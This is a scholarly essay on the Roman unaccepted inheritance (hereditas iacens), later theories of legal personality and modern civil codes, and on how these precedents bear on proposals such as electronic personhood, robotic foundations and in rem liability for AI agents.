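# The Roman Unaccepted Inheritance (Hereditas Iacens) as a Precedent for Limited Legal Personality of AI

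## How Roman law treated an inheritance that no one had accepted

*Hereditas iacens*, literally an inheritance "lying" unclaimed, is a dead person's estate between the death and the moment an heir accepts it. It had no owner in Roman law, but the jurists let it gain property, keep its claims against debtors and stay bound by its debts, and they described it as filling the place of a person. People arguing about the legal status of artificial intelligence now cite it as an old example of something that held a few rights without being a full person. Most of the jurists' decisions come from small cases about slaves, sureties and missing goods.

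A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name, such as a human being or, today, a company or a city. Legal capacity is the ability to hold a particular right or duty, or to perform a particular legal act. A baby, for example, has the capacity to own a house but not to sell it. A Roman heir (*heres*) took over the dead person's whole legal position, including the debts, and for most of Roman history he had to pay any shortfall himself.

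The evidence comes mainly from two works that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The Digest is an anthology of excerpts from jurists, most of whom wrote between the first and third centuries. A reference such as D.46.1.22 gives the book, title and excerpt. The Institutes (Inst.) is a textbook. Many English readers know the Digest through Scott's *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), which mistranslates two of the passages that matter most here.

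### Why there was a gap

The Institutes sort heirs into three kinds (Inst. 2.19), and with two of them the estate was never without an heir. A slave named heir by his own master became free, and became heir, at the moment of the master's death, whether or not he wanted to. Moyle's 1913 translation explains that masters with doubtful finances did this so that creditors would treat the slave as the insolvent party when they sold the estate, which spared the master's name. Sons, daughters and other descendants still under the dead man's power also became heirs immediately and without a choice. A reason the Institutes give for calling them family heirs is that they already counted, to some extent, as owners while he lived. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, let them abstain from a ruinous estate.

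Everyone else was an outside heir, including friends, brothers, sons whom the father had released from his power, and any child inheriting from a mother, since women never had children in their power. An outside heir could take time to decide, and wills of the classical period commonly gave him a hundred days. He had good reason to be careful, because acceptance (*aditio*) was final for anyone over twenty-five. The emperor Hadrian once rescued a man of full age who had accepted and then discovered a huge debt, but as a personal favour. Gordian extended the protection to soldiers, and only Justinian let heirs in general accept without owing more than the estate was worth, provided they followed his rules.

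So for weeks or months the inheritance had no owner, because the dead man could not own anything and the heir had not yet accepted. Gaius, a second-century law teacher, states in his Institutes (2.9) that until there is an heir, the things in an inheritance are nobody's property. Applied literally, this rule would have been disastrous, because ownerless things in Rome generally went to whoever took them first, and a debt cannot exist without both a debtor and a creditor.

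### Whose place the estate took

Florentinus, another jurist, considers whether a creditor whose debtor has died can take a surety, meaning a third party who guarantees the debt, before anyone accepts the inheritance. He allows it where there is an estate, because *hereditas personae vice fungitur*, the estate performs the function of a person (D.46.1.22). A surety's promise depends on someone else's obligation, and Julian, writing in the second century, describes a case where that obligation is missing (D.46.1.11). A son under his father's power borrows money contrary to a decree of the senate, and dies. The lender cannot then take a surety from the father, because the father owes nothing and, in Scott's translation, "there is no estate for which sureties can become liable".

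Florentinus adds that a town, a *decuria* and a partnership do the same. A *decuria* was a panel or company of men, so he is comparing the estate with groups. Scott's translation obscures this by printing "decurion", which would be a town councillor and so already a person. The Latin *persona* also meant a mask or a part in a play, and Wu (2010) argues in *Lost in Translation* that the modern legal "person" comes from nineteenth-century German jurists, not from the Roman word. The dispute over whether the estate "was" a person largely came later. Florentinus answered a narrower question by pointing to the estate's function.

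Pomponius, a contemporary of Gaius, takes the unaccepted estate to play the part of the heir (D.46.2.24). In his example, Sempronius owes a creditor money, and Titius promises to owe it instead if a certain event happens. Roman lawyers called this replacement of one debt by another novation. Titius dies, and the event happens before anyone accepts his inheritance. Pomponius holds that the novation still works because the promise passes to Titius's heir, *cuius personam interim hereditas sustinet* ("whose part the estate sustains in the meantime"). Scott's translation reverses this relation by having the heir represent the estate.

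Earlier in the same title, Ulpian discusses a novation in which the condition attaches to the old debt rather than the new promise (D.46.2.14.1). The novation still has to wait until the condition is met. Ulpian reports Marcellus's view of a case in which the state deports the new promisor during the wait, a penalty that stripped a man of his citizenship and property. The novation then fails even if the condition is later met, because nobody remains who could be liable. If the promisor had died a citizen instead, his inheritance could have been liable.

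Ulpian wrote in the early third century that the estate sustains the *persona*, or role, of the deceased and not of the heir (D.41.1.34). Justinian's textbook, *Imperatoris Iustiniani Institutiones*, adopts this view, stating that an inheritance not yet accepted takes the role *non heredis futuri, sed defuncti*, "not of the future heir but of the deceased" (Inst. 2.14.2).

A stranger might make a will naming as his heir a slave who belonged to an unaccepted inheritance. A slave could take under a will only if his master had the capacity to take, so someone had to count as the master. The dead man's identity and legal capacity were known, while the future heir might be unknown or legally barred from inheriting. The Institutes also allow a slave who belongs to a child still in the womb to be named heir.

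Pomponius and Ulpian probably differed because each chose the wording that settled the case before him, so neither need have been wrong. Debts passed to the heir, while a slave's capacity to take under a will depended on his last owner.

Jurists also closed the gap between death and acceptance without a stand-in, by backdating the heir's succession. Florentinus himself writes that an heir who accepts, however late, counts as having succeeded the dead man from the moment of death (D.29.2.54). Paulus states the maxim that every inheritance, even one accepted later, is continuous with the time of death (D.50.17.138). Celsus says more cautiously that *almost* all the rights of heirs are treated as if the heirs had succeeded at once (D.50.17.193).

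The two devices usually give the same result, so nobody had to choose between them. Gaius records a case where the choice mattered (D.45.3.28.4). A slave belonging to the estate takes a promise from a third party for the benefit of the future heir. A slave could take a promise for his owner but not for an outsider. Proculus thought the promise void because the future heir was still an outsider on the day it was made. Cassius thought it valid because an heir who accepts is treated as having succeeded from the time of the death. Gaius agrees with Cassius and points out that the heir's household is likewise treated as in mourning from the day of the death, however long he took to accept.

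### What the estate could gain, and what it could not

An estate that no one had accepted could still gain property through its slaves, under a rule much older than the problem of such estates. A slave could own nothing. Whatever he received, by delivery, promise or any other means, went to his owner, even if the owner did not know about it or did not want it (*ignorantibus et invitis*, Inst. 2.9.3). Because the rule had never required any thought from the owner, it could be applied with little difficulty to an estate, which cannot think. Hermogenian, a late jurist, could therefore write that an estate "is often considered in law as an owner" and that it acquires what its slaves acquire (D.41.1.61, as translated in *The Civil Law*).

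The word "often" matters, because Hermogenian goes straight on to an exception. If a stranger's will names the estate's slave as heir, the naming is valid, but the slave cannot accept without his master's order, because acceptance would make the master liable for debts. An estate cannot give orders, so the stranger's inheritance has to wait until the slave's estate has an heir. In all these cases the slave acts and the estate only holds property, so the estate could not take the owner's place where the law required the owner to act or decide personally.

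The *lex Aquilia*, the old statute on wrongful damage, gave the claim for a killed slave to his owner. Ulpian asks who can sue if the slave belonged to an unaccepted inheritance and so had no owner (D.9.2.13.2). Following Celsus, he answers that the statute was intended to compensate owners for their losses, so the estate will count as the owner (*dominus ergo hereditas habebitur*). He adds that the heir can sue once he has accepted the inheritance.

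A usufruct was the right to use someone else's property and keep its produce, normally for the holder's lifetime. Hermogenian says that it cannot exist without a person to enjoy it, so an unaccepted estate cannot acquire one through a slave. Paulus likewise rejects a promise of a usufruct made to such a slave (D.45.3.26), but he allows a will to leave one to the same slave. A legacy of a usufruct does not vest until there is an heir, while an unconditional promise has to bind somebody at once or not at all.

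The estate also could not be the victim of ordinary theft, although it could be the victim of a killing. Roman law distinguished possession from ownership, and possession required both physical control of a thing and the intention to hold it. Paulus writes that a madman who touches an object does not begin to possess it, just as a sleeper does not begin to possess an object placed in his hand (D.41.2.1.3). The jurist Scaevola, whom Ulpian quotes at D.47.4.1.15, applies this to inheritances. Theft is an attack on possession, and an estate cannot possess anything because it has neither physical control nor intention. Julian allowed exceptions for goods that the dead man had pledged or lent out, because a living person had an interest in them that a thief could injure.

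Earlier law had gone further by letting a stranger who took goods from an unaccepted inheritance become their owner after keeping them for a year, even if he knew they were not his. Gaius, who describes the rule with evident distaste, thinks earlier Romans wanted to frighten heirs into accepting quickly, so that someone would keep up the family rites and creditors would have someone to sue (2.52–58). Under Hadrian the senate let heirs recover such goods. Marcus Aurelius then backed a separate offence of plundering an inheritance. The Digest gives it a short title (D.47.19), in which Ulpian explains that it covers cases where no action for theft is available.

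By the same logic, an estate should not have been able to complete *usucapio*, which also rests on possession. Under this rule, a good-faith buyer who had bought from a non-owner became owner after holding the thing long enough, in classical law one year for movables and two for land. The jurists nevertheless let the period keep running after the buyer's death. If the buyer of a slave dies and the period ends after his death, Pomponius gives the slave to the heir even though the heir has never had possession of him, so long as nobody else has taken him meanwhile (D.41.4.6.2). Julian goes further. If a man dies while the period is running in his favour on a piece of land, and the slaves he left in charge then leave it, meaning to abandon it, the heir still gets the benefit of the time (D.41.4.7). It is hard to find a principle in this beyond not wanting an heir to lose property because of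 a death.

### A shopkeeper's estate, 1 March to 1 June

Suppose a shopkeeper dies on 1 March. His will leaves everything to a friend, an outside heir, who accepts on 1 June. All sums are in sesterces.

On 12 April a customer promises 100 to Stichus, the slave who minds the shop. A slave's ability to take a promise came from his owner, and the Institutes let a slave who belonged to an estate derive it from the dead man. Whatever he was promised went to the estate, and through the estate to whoever became heir (Inst. 3.17 pr.). So from 12 April the estate, not Stichus, holds a claim for 100. Nobody can sue on it in April or May, since a slave had no standing in a civil court and the friend is not yet heir. On 1 June the friend becomes heir and acquires the claim, and he can sue that day if the money is due.

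Julian discusses a loan that a slave had made from his *peculium*, the fund a master let a slave manage. If the master has died and the debtor, not knowing this, repays the slave before anyone accepts the inheritance, the debtor is free of the debt (D.46.3.32). The requirement that he not know suggests that a debtor who had heard of the death would be paying at his own risk.

On 3 May a careless carter kills a second slave, whose highest value over the past year was 5,000. The estate counts as the owner and holds the claim under the *lex Aquilia*, but again the claim can't be pursued yet. From 1 June the friend can sue for 5,000, which the statute doubles to 10,000 if the carter denies liability and loses.

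On 20 May a stranger carries off cloth worth 200. Ordinarily, a thief who was not caught in the act owed his victim a penalty of twice the value, here 400, as well as the cloth itself. The estate has no claim to this penalty on 20 May, and the friend does not acquire one when he accepts the inheritance on 1 June. His acceptance makes him owner from 1 March, but it does not give him possession of the cloth in May. From 1 June he can recover the cloth, either as its owner or by the general action for an inheritance, and the stranger faces prosecution for plundering an inheritance. The result would be the same if the stranger had come on 2 June, after the acceptance but before the friend had taken possession of the stock.

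The shopkeeper also died owing a supplier 300. The debt survives him, and the supplier can take a valid surety for it in April, as in Florentinus's case. The supplier cannot sue the friend before 1 June. However, creditors could ask the praetor to set a deadline for the friend's decision. Where the delay threatened them, they could also have a curator put in charge of the goods, who could bring and defend claims in the meantime.

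If the friend refuses on 1 June, the inheritance passes to a substitute named in the will or, failing that, to the nearest relative. That person's acceptance also takes effect retroactively from 1 March. The claims for 100 and 5,000 pass with the inheritance, and the friend will never have held either of them.

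## Whether the estate was a person: from Savigny to the modern codes

Between 12 April and 1 June the shopkeeper's estate includes a claim for 100. The Roman jurists knew where that claim would end up and had little need to decide whose it was in the meantime. Later lawyers mostly assumed that a right must have a holder. Some said the holder was the dead man, some the future heir and some the estate itself. A few dropped the assumption and said that nobody held the claim.

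### The dead man, the heir, the estate or nobody

The argument that the estate represents the dead man starts from Ulpian and Justinian's Institutes, where the estate sustains the role of the deceased. Binder (1907), in *Das Problem der juristischen Persönlichkeit*, records that in the eighteenth century Kreittmayr, who wrote the standard notes on the Bavarian civil code, still gave heir and testator as an example of two people whom the law counts as one.

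French jurists had their own reason for this view. Charles Aubry and Charles Rau taught that everyone has one patrimony, made up of all their assets and debts, and that nobody can have more than one. *Leçons de droit civil* (2022) explains that people could therefore transfer individual rights but never the patrimony itself, so at death the assets would scatter and no longer be available to pay the debts. French law avoided this with the fiction that the heir continues the dead person's personality.

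According to Khodyko's *Лежачее наследство*, hardly anyone now defends the view that the dead man holds the estate's rights, because death ends legal capacity and rights require a holder with capacity. The claim for 100 is even harder to attribute to the dead shopkeeper, since the customer made his promise six weeks after the death.

Cassius and Florentinus backdate the heir's succession to the death, which suggests that the estate may instead have belonged to the future heir all along. The Russian jurist V. A. Belov argues that it belongs to the heirs both before and after acceptance, though in different ways. Khodyko objects that acceptance would then have almost no effect. This view also makes it impossible to know who holds the estate until somebody accepts it.

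Two Roman jurists support treating the estate itself as a person: Florentinus remarks that it performs the function of one, and Hermogenian that the law often considers it an owner. Kukhariev (2022), in *Феномен лежачої спадщини у спадковому праві*, reports that the Russian civil lawyer Gabriel Shershenevich concluded that the estate is a juristic person with its own rights and duties, because the old holder has gone and the new one has not arrived. Textbooks of Roman law disagree. Bonfante, in *Instituciones de derecho romano*, lists the unaccepted inheritance among juristic persons, with foundations and the treasury. Sciascia (1955), in *Sinopse de Direito Romano*, states flatly that it is not one.

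Both men worked from the same Digest, so they probably disagreed about what "person" means. Ibragimov (2024) presents two definitions in *Asset Partitioning and Legal Personality*. For Shershenevich, legal persons are the points to which the law attaches rights. For Nikolai Alekseev, another Russian theorist, a person is whatever the law recognizes as an end in itself. The estate meets Shershenevich's definition as soon as it acquires the claim for 100, but it doesn't meet Alekseev's, because the law preserves it for the sake of heirs and creditors.

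Gaius supports the last answer, that nobody holds the rights. The historian of Roman law Sergei Muromtsev thought lawyers should accept that rights can temporarily have no holder. Khodyko argues that an ownerless estate, unlike an abandoned chair, is not open to the first taker, because the law reserves it for a limited circle of people and protects it until one of them or the local community takes it.

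### Savigny, Windscheid and Brinz

Binder dates the legal "person" earlier than Wu does, to the medieval church lawyers who first applied the term to a corporation as a single subject of rights. Pope Innocent IV called such a body a fictitious person. The lawyers asked practical questions, such as whether the church could excommunicate a corporation, or whether a corporation could swear an oath or stand as godmother at a baptism. Innocent thought not, because a corporation is a mere concept that has no will and can act only through its members.

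Later civil lawyers who wanted corporations to answer for wrongs used the same fiction. They argued that if the law could pretend that a corporation was a person, it could also pretend that the corporation had a soul, and punish it. Binder calls this argument a caricature. Still, the fiction served equally well to excuse corporations and to convict them, so calling a corporation a fictional person does not settle whether it is liable.

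Friedrich Carl von Savigny turned these working rules into a theoretical problem in the second volume of his *System des heutigen römischen Rechts* (1840), where he asked who can be the bearer of a legal relation. Drawing on moral philosophy, he argued that law exists for the sake of each human being's freedom, so the original concept of a person coincides with that of a human being. In his view, anything else that holds property is an artificial subject, admitted by a legal fiction.

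Savigny treated inheritances in a section of their own (§ 102), not among these artificial subjects, and explained the Roman personification as a device for keeping acquisitions through the estate's slaves valid. Much of the Roman evidence fits this explanation. In *Special Cases (cont.)* (2010), a chapter of his study of Roman slavery, W. W. Buckland describes the slave as the estate's "mouthpiece or agent" and attributes the prominence of such slaves in the texts to the unaccepted estate. But Savigny's explanation does not fit Florentinus's case of the surety or Pomponius's novation, where the estate stands in for a debtor and no slave acts.

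Bernhard Windscheid, whose textbook dominated German private law later in the century, wrote on the unaccepted estate in 1853. He accepted that rights and duties can exist without a subject. According to Ibragimov, Windscheid explained that lawyers still invent one because people have a deep-rooted feeling that there must be a person behind a right, and they imagine one where they find none. On this view, personifying the estate is a harmless habit of thought that adds nothing to the estate's rights.

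Alois Brinz attacked the artificial person on different grounds. He argued that property can belong either to someone or to a purpose, and that lawyers who call a foundation a person are only describing property that belongs to a purpose. The Civil Code of Quebec similarly provides that property belongs to persons or to the State or, in certain cases, is appropriated to a purpose. Quebec uses this rule for trusts. Brinz's idea suits a hospital fund better than an inheritance, whose only purpose is to pay the creditors and reach an heir, and which then disappears.

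Ludwig Enneccerus, a later German textbook writer, thought it simpler to recognise the purpose-bound organisation as a legal subject than to rebuild private law around assets without owners. Ibragimov, writing about Russian investment funds, agrees for practical reasons. It is unclear who is party to a contract the fund's manager signs, and whether debts move when one manager replaces another. Both questions would be easy to answer if the fund itself were the party.

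Binder maintains that when the Roman jurists wrote that an estate sustains someone's role, they were only formulating working principles and had no theory of juristic persons in mind. P. W. Duff, in *Personality in Roman Private Law* (1938), likewise found rules for towns, associations and estates but no general theory of what made something a legal person. So it is risky to say that Roman law "recognised the estate as a legal person".

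### How modern codes deal with the gap

*El derecho hereditario*, a Spanish law review article, argues that to settle who holds the estate, one must first ask when the heir acquires it. The modern codes support this. Suppose the same shopkeeper dies on 1 March under each code.

In Germany there is no gap in ownership. Under section 1922 of the Civil Code (BGB) the whole estate passes to the heir at the death, subject to his right to disclaim it under section 1942. The friend therefore owns the shop on 1 March, even if he has never heard of the will. Section 857 gives him possession too, so someone who carries off cloth on 20 May interferes with the friend's possession, which was impossible in Rome. The friend normally has six weeks to disclaim, counted from the court's notice of the will, and if he stays silent he has accepted. If he disclaims in time, the law treats the estate as having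 gone to the next person in line from the start.

German law must still deal with an undecided heir. Creditors cannot sue the friend before he accepts (section 1958), but they can ask the court to appoint a *Nachlasspfleger*, a curator of the estate (section 1961). The curator represents the eventual heir, whoever that is, and not the estate.

Austria's Civil Code (ABGB) of 1811 originally treated the estate, before acceptance, as if the dead person still possessed it. For deaths from 2017, the reformed section 546 instead has the estate continue the dead person's legal position "as a juristic person", which is how most Austrian lawyers already saw it. The estate remains a juristic person even after acceptance, because the heir succeeds to it only when the court makes a transfer order. Until then, an heir who has accepted does not own the assets, but can manage and represent the estate after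 showing a right to inherit (section 810). A human being must therefore still act for the estate, even though it has the fullest legal personality in this group.

Italian law is less explicit about the estate's status. If the person called to inherit has neither accepted nor taken possession of any of the goods, article 528 of the Civil Code provides for a court to appoint a curator. Under the articles that follow, the curator draws up an inventory, pursues the estate's claims, answers claims against it and can pay its debts with the court's authorisation. The curator's role ends when an heir accepts, and acceptance takes effect from the death. The code does not declare the estate a person or identify anyone as the debtor before acceptance.

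Portugal separates legal personality from the capacity to be a party to a lawsuit, which its Code of Civil Procedure calls *personalidade judiciária*. Every legal person has that capacity, and article 12 extends it to a list of things that need not be legal persons. The list begins with the unaccepted inheritance and ends with ships, which have the capacity only where special legislation provides for it. It also includes associations without personality and the body of co-owners of an apartment building.

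Article 6.1.4 of the Spanish Civil Procedure Act (LEC) admits as parties any separate patrimonies that temporarily lack a holder, or whose holder has lost the power to manage them. This covers unaccepted inheritances without naming them, as well as an insolvent person's assets. Whoever administers such a patrimony by law represents it in court. Article 6 also admits a child conceived but not yet born, whom the Roman jurists had compared with the estate.

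Brazil shows most clearly that an estate can have standing in court even when its property has an owner. Under the Civil Code an inheritance passes to the heirs immediately, much as in Germany, yet article 75 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets the undivided estate sue and be sued through its administrator, the *inventariante*. The article lists the *herança jacente* separately, with a curator to represent it, and this arises only when there is no will and no known heir. So in Brazil the friend would own the stock from 1 March, and the supplier could still bring his claim for 300 against the estate.

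Ukrainian courts have given heirs ownership in stages. An heir normally has six months to declare acceptance, and the Civil Code backdates it so that the estate belongs to the heir from the date of death. In January 2013 the Supreme Court of Ukraine held that an heir could possess and use an inherited flat, and defend those rights in court, from the date of death, but could dispose of it only after registering ownership. Judges were still following that ruling in 2022. Kukhariev objects that Ukrainian law does not let ownership arise in stages. His view leads to much the same outcome for the heir, who owns the flat from the date of death but is temporarily restricted from selling it, like a homeowner who needs a mortgage lender's consent.

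The law can therefore separate owning property, owing debts, appearing in court and having a representative. Portugal and Spain let the estate appear in court without granting it legal personality, while Italy relies on a curator. Germany gives the estate none of these capacities and still protects heirs and creditors, which weakens any argument that the device was necessary. When ownership passes without waiting for the heir's acceptance, the law has a much smaller gap to fill.

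### Holmes, Gray and Salmond

English law had little need to invent such an estate, because an executor's title to the property dates from the death. If there is no executor, the property now vests in the Public Trustee, a public official, until a court appoints an administrator. English-speaking theorists therefore took the example from Roman law and its German commentators.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Common Law* (1881), used Roman inheritance to explain how one person can take over another's legal position. The heir counted as the same person as the deceased, and he inherited a bundle of rights and duties that lawyers could separate from the man who had held them. Holmes argued that lawyers then extended this identity to sales between the living, so that a buyer of land could add the seller's years of use to his own. His account of this continuity does not require the estate to be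 a new kind of legal person.

In *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909), John Chipman Gray defined a person as a subject of legal rights and duties, which could include almost anything. Gray thought that exercising a right takes a will, but that the law can attribute someone else's will to a holder who has none, as it attributes a guardian's will to a baby. An estate with a curator fits this scheme easily. Alekseev, as Ibragimov reports, distinguished estates from slaves: a legislature that frees a slave restores legal effect to a will he already had, whereas making an estate a person gives it no will. Ibragimov does not think this rules out personhood for the estate, since a legal rule can provide a substitute for the missing will.

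John Salmond's *Jurisprudence* (1902) treats the estate as one of several kinds of legal person. Salmond denied that the dead keep any rights, even over their own property before a successor takes it. But he held that the law may create any number of kinds of legal person. He thought English law had created only corporations. Other systems had also personified institutions, such as hospitals and universities, and funds set aside for special uses. His examples of such funds include a dead man's property.

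## How the precedent entered the debate on AI, with foundations and ships

### The European Parliament's electronic person

Salmond thought the law could make a legal person out of almost anything, even a fund. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of dealing with the damage robots cause. One option, in paragraph 59(f), was that "in the long run" at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also cover robots that make their own decisions or deal independently with third parties.

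This was the last of six options. The other five, four of which Iannì and Monterossi summarise in an article on robots and liability, concerned how to pay for damage. Owners or producers might have to insure certain robots, as drivers insure cars. A compensation fund might pay for damage that no insurance covered. Anyone who contributed to the fund might get limited liability in return. There might be one fund for all autonomous robots or one for each category. Each robot might also have a number in a public register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits of its liability. Such a fund would be a separate patrimony, a set of assets kept apart from anyone's other property to pay particular debts, and it could pay without the robot being a legal person.

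In its resolution, the Parliament asked only for a study of the implications of electronic personality, and the Commission never proposed the status. Later writers sometimes overstate the resolution. Jacinto (2025), in *Studi sulle ‘soggettività problematiche’*, for example, writes that the Parliament asked for electronic personality itself.

In paragraph 7 of its October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, the Parliament called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The Parliament accepted that a system's opacity and autonomy can make it impossible to trace an injury to a particular human decision, but held that the people who create, maintain or control the risk should be liable anyway. Pizzetti (2025) writes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that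 this approach has led the EU to treat even the most advanced AI systems as products.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates inherent reasons for making something a legal person, such as its moral worth or autonomy, from instrumental ones, which appeal to a practical benefit such as clearer accountability. He thinks neither kind yet justifies personhood for AI. The Parliament's reason in 2017 was instrumental, since it wanted something that could pay victims. Jacinto notes that campaigners for animals or rivers want to protect the new legal subject, while the debate on AI is mostly about protecting everyone else from the AI.

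The Roman jurists also had practical reasons for treating an unaccepted inheritance in some ways like a person, and none of them thought that it deserved rights. The precedent therefore appeals to anyone who wants to decide who pays for an accident involving a machine without first settling whether the machine can think or feel.

### Who cites the inheritance

Neither resolution mentions the unaccepted inheritance. The 2017 resolution opens with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. Lawyers who apply Roman law to AI mostly compare AI to a slave, who could make contracts for his owner without having rights of his own. In 1999 the Canadian lawyer Ian Kerr, writing about software agents in electronic commerce, cited two passages of Justinian's textbook that deal with slaves of an unaccepted inheritance (Inst. 2.14.2 and 3.17 pr.). He used them to show that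 slaves had no legal personality, not to make a point about the estate.

Jacinto comes closer, because he discusses both the inheritance and AI. He goes through things whose legal status has been in dispute, starting with estates and other "patrimonies without a subject", then unborn children, future generations, animals, nature and finally AI. But he doesn't argue that AI may have rights because an estate once had them.

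He writes that Justinian's law recognised a sort of legal personality in the estate, whereas the historians Binder and Duff found only working rules. He also reports a nineteenth-century objection to treating the estate as a separate person. The estate would have to inherit from the dead man, and the heir would then have to inherit from the estate, but Roman heirs succeeded the dead man directly.

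Jacinto comes closest to connecting the two subjects in a footnote. Some writers want to give a machine its own fund to protect people who deal with it. Jacinto remarks that such a fund would make it easy to recognise the machine as a "passive" subject, one that others can claim against, and he refers readers back to his discussion of separate patrimonies.

That discussion includes an idea from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Jhering that explains the word "passive". Jhering denied that a right could exist without a holder, but he divided a right into an active side, the holder's power, and a passive side, the way the right ties up the thing it concerns. He thought the passive side could continue for a time without a holder. In the shopkeeper's estate in April, for example, nobody can yet enforce the estate's claims, but the goods remain tied to the debt of 300 owed to the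 supplier. A robot's fund could remain tied to the claims of accident victims in the same way, although Jacinto does not take the argument that far.

Other writers have looked for similar precedents and chosen different ones. In *Robot Companions as Case-Scenario for Assessing the “Subjectivity” of Autonomous Agents*, Stradella, Salvini and colleagues considered subjects in European law that are not persons: associations without legal personality, unborn children and animals. They found no convincing reason to add robots to the list. An association is a number of human beings acting together, an unborn child is a potential human being, and an animal can suffer. Several of these writers worked in Pisa, where the EU-funded RoboLaw project produced guidelines on regulating robots in 2014.

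The inheritance would have suited their problem better because an estate, though unlike a robot in most ways, has assets. They imagined a robot that buys food, medicine and bus tickets for a disabled person, and wondered whether it might have the limited legal capacity of a minor. Their difficulty was that a robot without assets can neither pay the shop nor compensate anyone it injures, so somebody else would have to be liable.

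In *Los fundamentos históricos del sistema jurídico versus la personalidad electrónica*, Rojo Gallego-Burín uses the history of legal personality to critically assess the Parliament's proposal. Legal history can therefore support arguments against electronic persons as well as for them. The Roman unaccepted inheritance seems so far to have played only a small part in either side's arguments. Although it is easy to argue that the inheritance is a precedent for AI, it is hard to find a published work that develops the argument.

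### A foundation for the robot

Foundations have a larger place in the debate, and Bonfante connected them with the unaccepted inheritance long before anyone discussed robots. Jacinto quotes him as calling it the first historical example in Roman law of what underlies a foundation. A foundation is a legal person made of assets tied to a purpose, with managers but no owners or members. Bonfante argued that an unaccepted inheritance also has no group of people to treat as a legal person.

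In 2024 the Spanish civil lawyer Guillermo Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla proposed a "robotic foundation". He agreed with most of his colleagues that robots are, for now, simply things under human control. But he suggested giving them the legal personality of a foundation in the future, so that the foundation's assets could pay for the damage they cause.

Suppose a company puts €50,000 into such a foundation for a delivery robot, and the robot knocks down a cyclist. If the law makes the foundation strictly liable, she can recover losses of €20,000 from it without showing who at the company was at fault. If her losses are €80,000, she is €30,000 short unless the company or an insurer must also pay. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how much money the company puts in and who else is liable.

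Pérez Escolar (2025), in *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial*, rejects the comparison with foundations and describes such assimilations as impossible in her subtitle. Under article 34 of the Spanish Constitution, a foundation must serve the general interest, and the Foundations Act of 2002 adds that its purpose must benefit general categories of people, not chosen individuals. She argues that a fund for compensating a robot's victims does not serve the general interest.

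This is a good objection to using the existing Spanish form, but it does not apply much beyond it. German law allows a foundation for any lasting purpose that does not endanger the common good, including the support of a single family. Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla was also writing about the future, so he could reply that parliament should create a new kind of foundation.

A more general worry, which Jacinto raises about companies, is that a separate legal person protects the people behind it. Under article 2740 of the Italian Civil Code, debtors answer for their debts with all their present and future assets. If the machine were a company with its own assets, its maker and owner could say that the victim had a claim only against the machine. This might, he grants, speed up the technology's development and make the law more certain, but the cyclist with losses of €80,000 would bear the cost.

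The company he has in mind comes from Shawn Bayern, an American law professor. Bayern argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by its own rules to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no members. Such a company would effectively be a foundation. Jacinto reports two objections by the German lawyer Thomas Riehm. The first is that it is unclear whether the legal person would be the individual machine or the whole system. The second is that a machine has no instinct for economic survival, so the fear of bankruptcy would not make it careful. The first problem seems easier to solve, because the founder can specify in the founding document which machine it covers. The second objection also applies to an inheritance, which cannot fear bankruptcy either, but an inheritance does not drive into people, as a machine can.

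A fund can also exist without legal personality. Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, treats a trust as assets set aside for a purpose, not as a holder of rights. In December 2024 it held that a land register entry made against a trust instead of its trustee was void because it named a subject that does not exist. Tax law nevertheless lists trusts as payers of corporate income tax. In 2021 the court explained that the legislature can make something a taxpayer without making it a subject of private law, provided it has separate assets. Jacinto cites a similar view of AI, that a machine with its own fund would have an economic existence as an object but would not become a subject.

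### Suing the ship

The other common example comes from maritime law. In many countries, a creditor with a claim against a ship, such as an unpaid crew member or the victim of a collision, can bring an action *in rem*, against the vessel itself. The court arrests the ship, usually by sending an officer to put a notice on board, and the ship may not leave port. The owner can free it by giving security for the claim. If nobody does, the court sells the ship and divides the proceeds among the creditors in a fixed order. The buyer takes the ship free of the old claims.

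Holmes discussed such claims in *The Common Law*. He imagined a collision caused by a leased ship. The lessee has put his own master in charge, so the owner has no control over the ship and is not to blame. The victim can still have the ship arrested and sold. Holmes thought that rules like this made sense only if the law had treated the ship as though it had a personality and could be liable even when its owner was not.

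English judges came to treat the shipowner, rather than the ship, as the real defendant. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in 1997, the Indian government had won a small judgment in India against a shipping company over part of a cargo of munitions. It then brought a much larger claim in England over the same cargo, this time in rem, against a ship. A statute barred a second action between the same parties, but the English action could have gone ahead if the ship had been a separate defendant. The House of Lords held that the shipping company was the real defendant in both actions, and the claim failed.

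*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, proposes similar treatment for AI agents that have no owner. It argues that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately, as practical problems require. One such problem is an agent that keeps making deals after the person who started it dies or disappears. If the law treated the agent like a ship, a creditor could sue without first finding an owner. The court could presumably seize whatever the agent controlled, such as an account or paid computing time, and pay creditors from that.

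Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard objected in the same year that actions in rem concern a thing in relation to a person. The English case supports their objection, and so does ordinary practice, because most owners come forward to get their ship back. Even when no owner appears, the court is deciding which people have a right to the ship's value, and this does not imply that the ship has any rights.

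But this objection leaves the practical proposal mostly intact. A court can arrest and sell a ship whose owner never appears, and the creditors get their money whichever theory the judges prefer. Portugal's procedural code, which puts ships on the same list as unaccepted inheritances, likewise leaves open whether either is a person. It matters more whether there is anything to seize. A ship is valuable and can only be in one port at a time, while an AI agent might control very little.

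### Partial legal capacity

German lawyers say that an entity has *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, when it has only the rights and duties that its function requires. The usual examples include a child conceived but not yet born, who can become an heir if later born alive, and a company that its founders have set up but not yet registered.

In 2019 the German lawyer Jan-Erik Schirmer proposed applying this to AI. He described autonomous systems as sophisticated servants and argued that the law should treat them as legal subjects as far as their role as servants required. Under this test, a system might need the capacity to act for its user, but it would not need rights that serve only their holder's interests.

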